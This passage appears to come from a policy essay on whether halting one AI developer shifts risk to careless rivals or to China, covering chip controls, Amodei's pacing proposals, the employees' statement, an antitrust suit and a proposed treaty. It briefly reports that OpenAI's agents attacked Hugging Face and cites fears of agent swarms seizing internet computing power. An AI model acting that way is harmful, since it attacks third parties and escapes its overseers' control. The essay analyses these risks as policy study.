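These estimates assume a permanent halt. Suppose instead that the group resumes work after three weeks with precautions that cut its risk from 20% to 10%, and that the delay lowers its chance of being first from 30% to 29%. Even if the rival with the 30% risk gains that whole point, the total risk falls by 2.8 points. A short halt that ends when the group takes precautions therefore reduces risk nearly as much as a closure after which the group's whole chance of being first passes to careful rivals, and it doesn't depend on who the rivals are.

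### How close China's developers are

American officials can apply the same rule to anyone in the United States who might take a halted group's place. They cannot apply it in China, so it matters how far behind Chinese developers are.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October for hacking, the ability that has worried the American government most.

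Both estimates cover only models that companies have released. Developers in both countries may have better unreleased ones, so the real gap could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

The United States is much further ahead in chips. In a policy paper covered by the AI news site The Decoder, Anthropic cites an estimate that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay so close with so little hardware of their own partly by using smuggled chips and renting computing power in foreign data centres.

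Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia's chips abroad without importing any. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips entirely.

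If Moonshot's forecast is right, the rule could widen the gap considerably and reduce the risk that a halt in the United States benefits China. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and companies have found ways around earlier chip controls. The rule also gives Chinese developers no reason to become more careful, because it depends on the customer's nationality. Moonshot's suppliers would need a licence however good its safety framework was.

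### Whether a halt would hand China the lead

People have objected that a halt would help foreign rivals for as long as they have discussed halting AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a forum discussion from the early 2010s, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on his conversations about the risks of advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. McGinnis argued much the same about bans that only some countries obey, as did Goertzel and Pitt. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applies the argument to proposals much milder than a halt.

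The objection that a halt would give China the lead is weak when the halt stops only one company. Suppose an American company leads, another American company is one month behind it, and the Chinese company Moonshot is three months behind it. Permanently closing the leader would shorten the American lead from three months to two. China would take the lead only if a Chinese developer were already ahead of every other American developer.

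The objection is much stronger against a halt on the whole American industry. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. If the two countries were level, he said, there would be no good options. With a lead of about three months, the United States could not spend six months on safety and still be ahead.

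However, a six-month American halt might not put China three months in front, because Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have to make the next advances themselves, with far fewer chips. They would still catch up during a long enough halt, but nobody knows how long that would take, because no leading country has ever stopped.

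How much it would matter if rivals took the lead is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also points out a contradiction, since Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, and an American lead would not give the American government control over such an AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins everything.

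Bauschard's questions are good, but they don't remove the displacement problem, because a foreign developer can cause a worldwide disaster without dominating anybody. The formula depends on whether that developer is more careless than the group it replaces, which can't be inferred from its being Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed their own safety commitments, but outsiders know little about how well they keep them, so an American official would have to guess at s.

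### Chips as a bargaining advantage

Supporters of restraint reply that the United States need not stop alone, because it controls access to advanced chips that China wants. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, said that access to these chips and the tools for making them is the most significant factor under American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic's policy paper argues that democracies should defend their lead in computing, and that China is most likely to engage on safety if they do. Anthropic benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

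Chip controls give the United States bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint. If it tightens them whatever China does, China gets nothing in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also backs three bills that would restrict chips further. Tighter controls might persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot win a race, and so make them readier to agree to slow it down. They might equally persuade those leaders that the United States intends to keep China behind for good, and so lead them to concentrate on making their own chips. The United States would make a clearer offer if it relaxed the controls when an inspected Chinese laboratory met a safety standard, though it would have to accept a stronger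 competitor.

The narrow gap between the two countries' models may also help them bargain, because both have cause to fear losing. A country two years ahead would have little reason to negotiate. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in the 2025 interview, because a country that fears losing also fears pausing. Both can be true, since a small lead makes it harder to slow down alone but gives both sides more to gain from slowing down together, provided each can check on the other.

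Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume, but go as slowly as they can without losing.

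This plan risks less than an open-ended halt, since the United States could end the pause after a few weeks with most of its lead intact. The main difficulty would be deciding when the talks had failed. Goertzel and Pitt expected countries that carried on to pull ahead during this kind of negotiation, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to prolong the talks.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

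AI companies face a similar problem among themselves. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

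Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the employees' request for the ability to slow down AI development. Perez counted 1,293 names by mid-September. The request was modest because it did not say that anyone should slow down yet. It was still unusual for competitors to say publicly that they could not stop by themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody in the race was willing to stop alone.

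Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack shook even Sam Altman, who said the world might have to pace AI development while society adapted. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that pacing would probably become necessary "at some point in the future".

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet's computing power. An extra year or two for safety research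 could greatly reduce the danger, he wrote.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
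3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Developers would keep training models rather than halt, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and the outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within the day. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft and notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had already come out against slowing down. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea, he adds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.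 A company in that position loses less than its rivals do if everyone slows down together.

The formula can be used to estimate what a pact among careful companies might do. Suppose its members have a combined 80% chance of building the first dangerous AI, with a 10% risk of disaster if they do, and outsiders have the other 20%, with a 30% risk. The total risk is 14%. If the pact halves its members' risk but shifts ten percentage points of their chance of being first to outsiders, the total falls to 12.5%. If it shifts twenty points, the total rises to 15%. A voluntary pact slows the companies that care enough to join, so it can easily shift work to less careful ones. A halt order against a careless group slows the outsiders instead, at least those in the same country.

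In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. He proposes instead that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait and has delayed a pre-training run by six weeks.

Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would put it off by about two weeks, and the six-week delay to pre-training by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland calls these figures highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a company with a lead of only three months could take precautions of this size and stay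 ahead, but the precautions would gain little time.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent every other paying customer in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that the executives' public replies to the essay amounted to an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. The subscribers cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

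The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing on a plan, since nobody had settled how much to slow down or how to punish a company that didn't. That answer would be weaker for a pact specific enough to prevent displacement, because numerical limits and inspectors would make it look much more like the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids.

Amodei had expected antitrust law to be an obstacle and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

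The subscribers who are suing do not object to a company choosing to slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to private firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". So even if they win, the government could still order every developer to meet the same standard. Their victory would strengthen the case for giving the government power to halt research, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, and companies that slowed down together would break the law.

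### A treaty to stop everyone

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that is the most detailed plan for keeping AI work from shifting to other countries when one country stops it. Barnett bases his own system of restraint on it. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move them into monitored data centres. The coalition would introduce the rules in stages.

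A permitted cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could use one to complete a forbidden run quickly.

If inspectors did not trust the monitoring devices in those data centres, states could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but states would also lose the use of existing models. Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure and the threat of force against countries that refuse to take part, which he thinks might work if only a few countries refused.

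He also warns that a state expecting a ban might buy chips beforehand and hide them. Even negotiating a treaty could therefore speed up the AI race.

*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes a book in which the economist James Miller imagines how mutual inspection might fail. An American president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's AI programmes, then realises that each would build a fake programme for the other to watch. The president orders the generals to proceed quickly. In another of Miller's scenes, the president attacks China with a thousand hydrogen bombs because its AI might have a 20% chance of destroying mankind.

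Miller's imaginary Chinese programme would be easy to hide because it has only twenty software engineers. A programme that needs tens of thousands of chips and a power station is much harder to fake or conceal, so mutual inspection is more realistic than it seemed when Miller wrote. The second scene is a better warning for a treaty that relies on threats of force, because countries that believe one violation could kill everyone might start a war over a mistaken report.

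Critics disagree about whether such a treaty is desirable. Amodei opposes a general stop for the reasons he gives against a pause, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland names the Scher agreement as one of two slowdown deals worth seeking, because he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. The treaty is much too strong for a government that only wants to halt careless groups. Such a government could seek a narrower agreement in which each country stops its own developers if they take no precautions, and lets the other's inspectors verify this.

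Nothing like either agreement existed in December 2026. The two governments had taken one small step in September, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not stop any group's research.

### Displacement under other policies

A government that worries about displacement could choose a different policy. The table compares a halt with the main alternatives on this question alone.

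| Policy | Who gains at home | Who gains abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Halt order against one group | Its closest competitors, however careful they are | Foreign developers, if no domestic competitor is close or if staff emigrate |
| Public funding for safe AI | The funded projects, if they are good enough to compete | Anyone who uses the methods they publish |
| Liability for harm | Groups with little money to lose | Developers whom the country's courts cannot reach |
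| Licensing | Groups that also meet the standard | Developers in countries without licences |

Public funding, which McGinnis preferred, shifts work toward safer groups, since it adds a careful one and gives nobody a reason to emigrate. If a funded project with a 5% risk takes ten percentage points of the chance of being first from rivals whose risk averages 15%, the total risk falls by one percentage point. The project's safety methods can also lower the risk from foreign groups that no government could halt. But a project able to compete with the leading companies would be very expensive, would add another competitor to the race, and would leave the careless group working as before.

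Liability discourages carelessness without shutting down any group, but it has the least effect on companies with little to lose. The firm in the earlier example risked $100 billion, whereas a start-up that could cause the same disaster might risk only $10 million. Dangerous work would therefore tend to move to companies like the start-up. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants regulation as well as liability because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

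Licensing handles displacement within a country better than a single halt order does, because any domestic group that takes over the work must meet the same standard. If the standard keeps every licensed group's risk at or below 10%, refusing a licence to a group with a 20% risk reduces the total risk as long as that group's work stays in the country. If some of the work goes to foreign groups with a 30% risk, the refusal still reduces the total risk as long as less than half of the work moves abroad.

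A halt law can keep careless competitors from benefiting when another developer is stopped, if officials apply one published test to every developer above a certain size. A careless competitor would then be the next to receive an order. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 did not have this effect because it applied to only one company.
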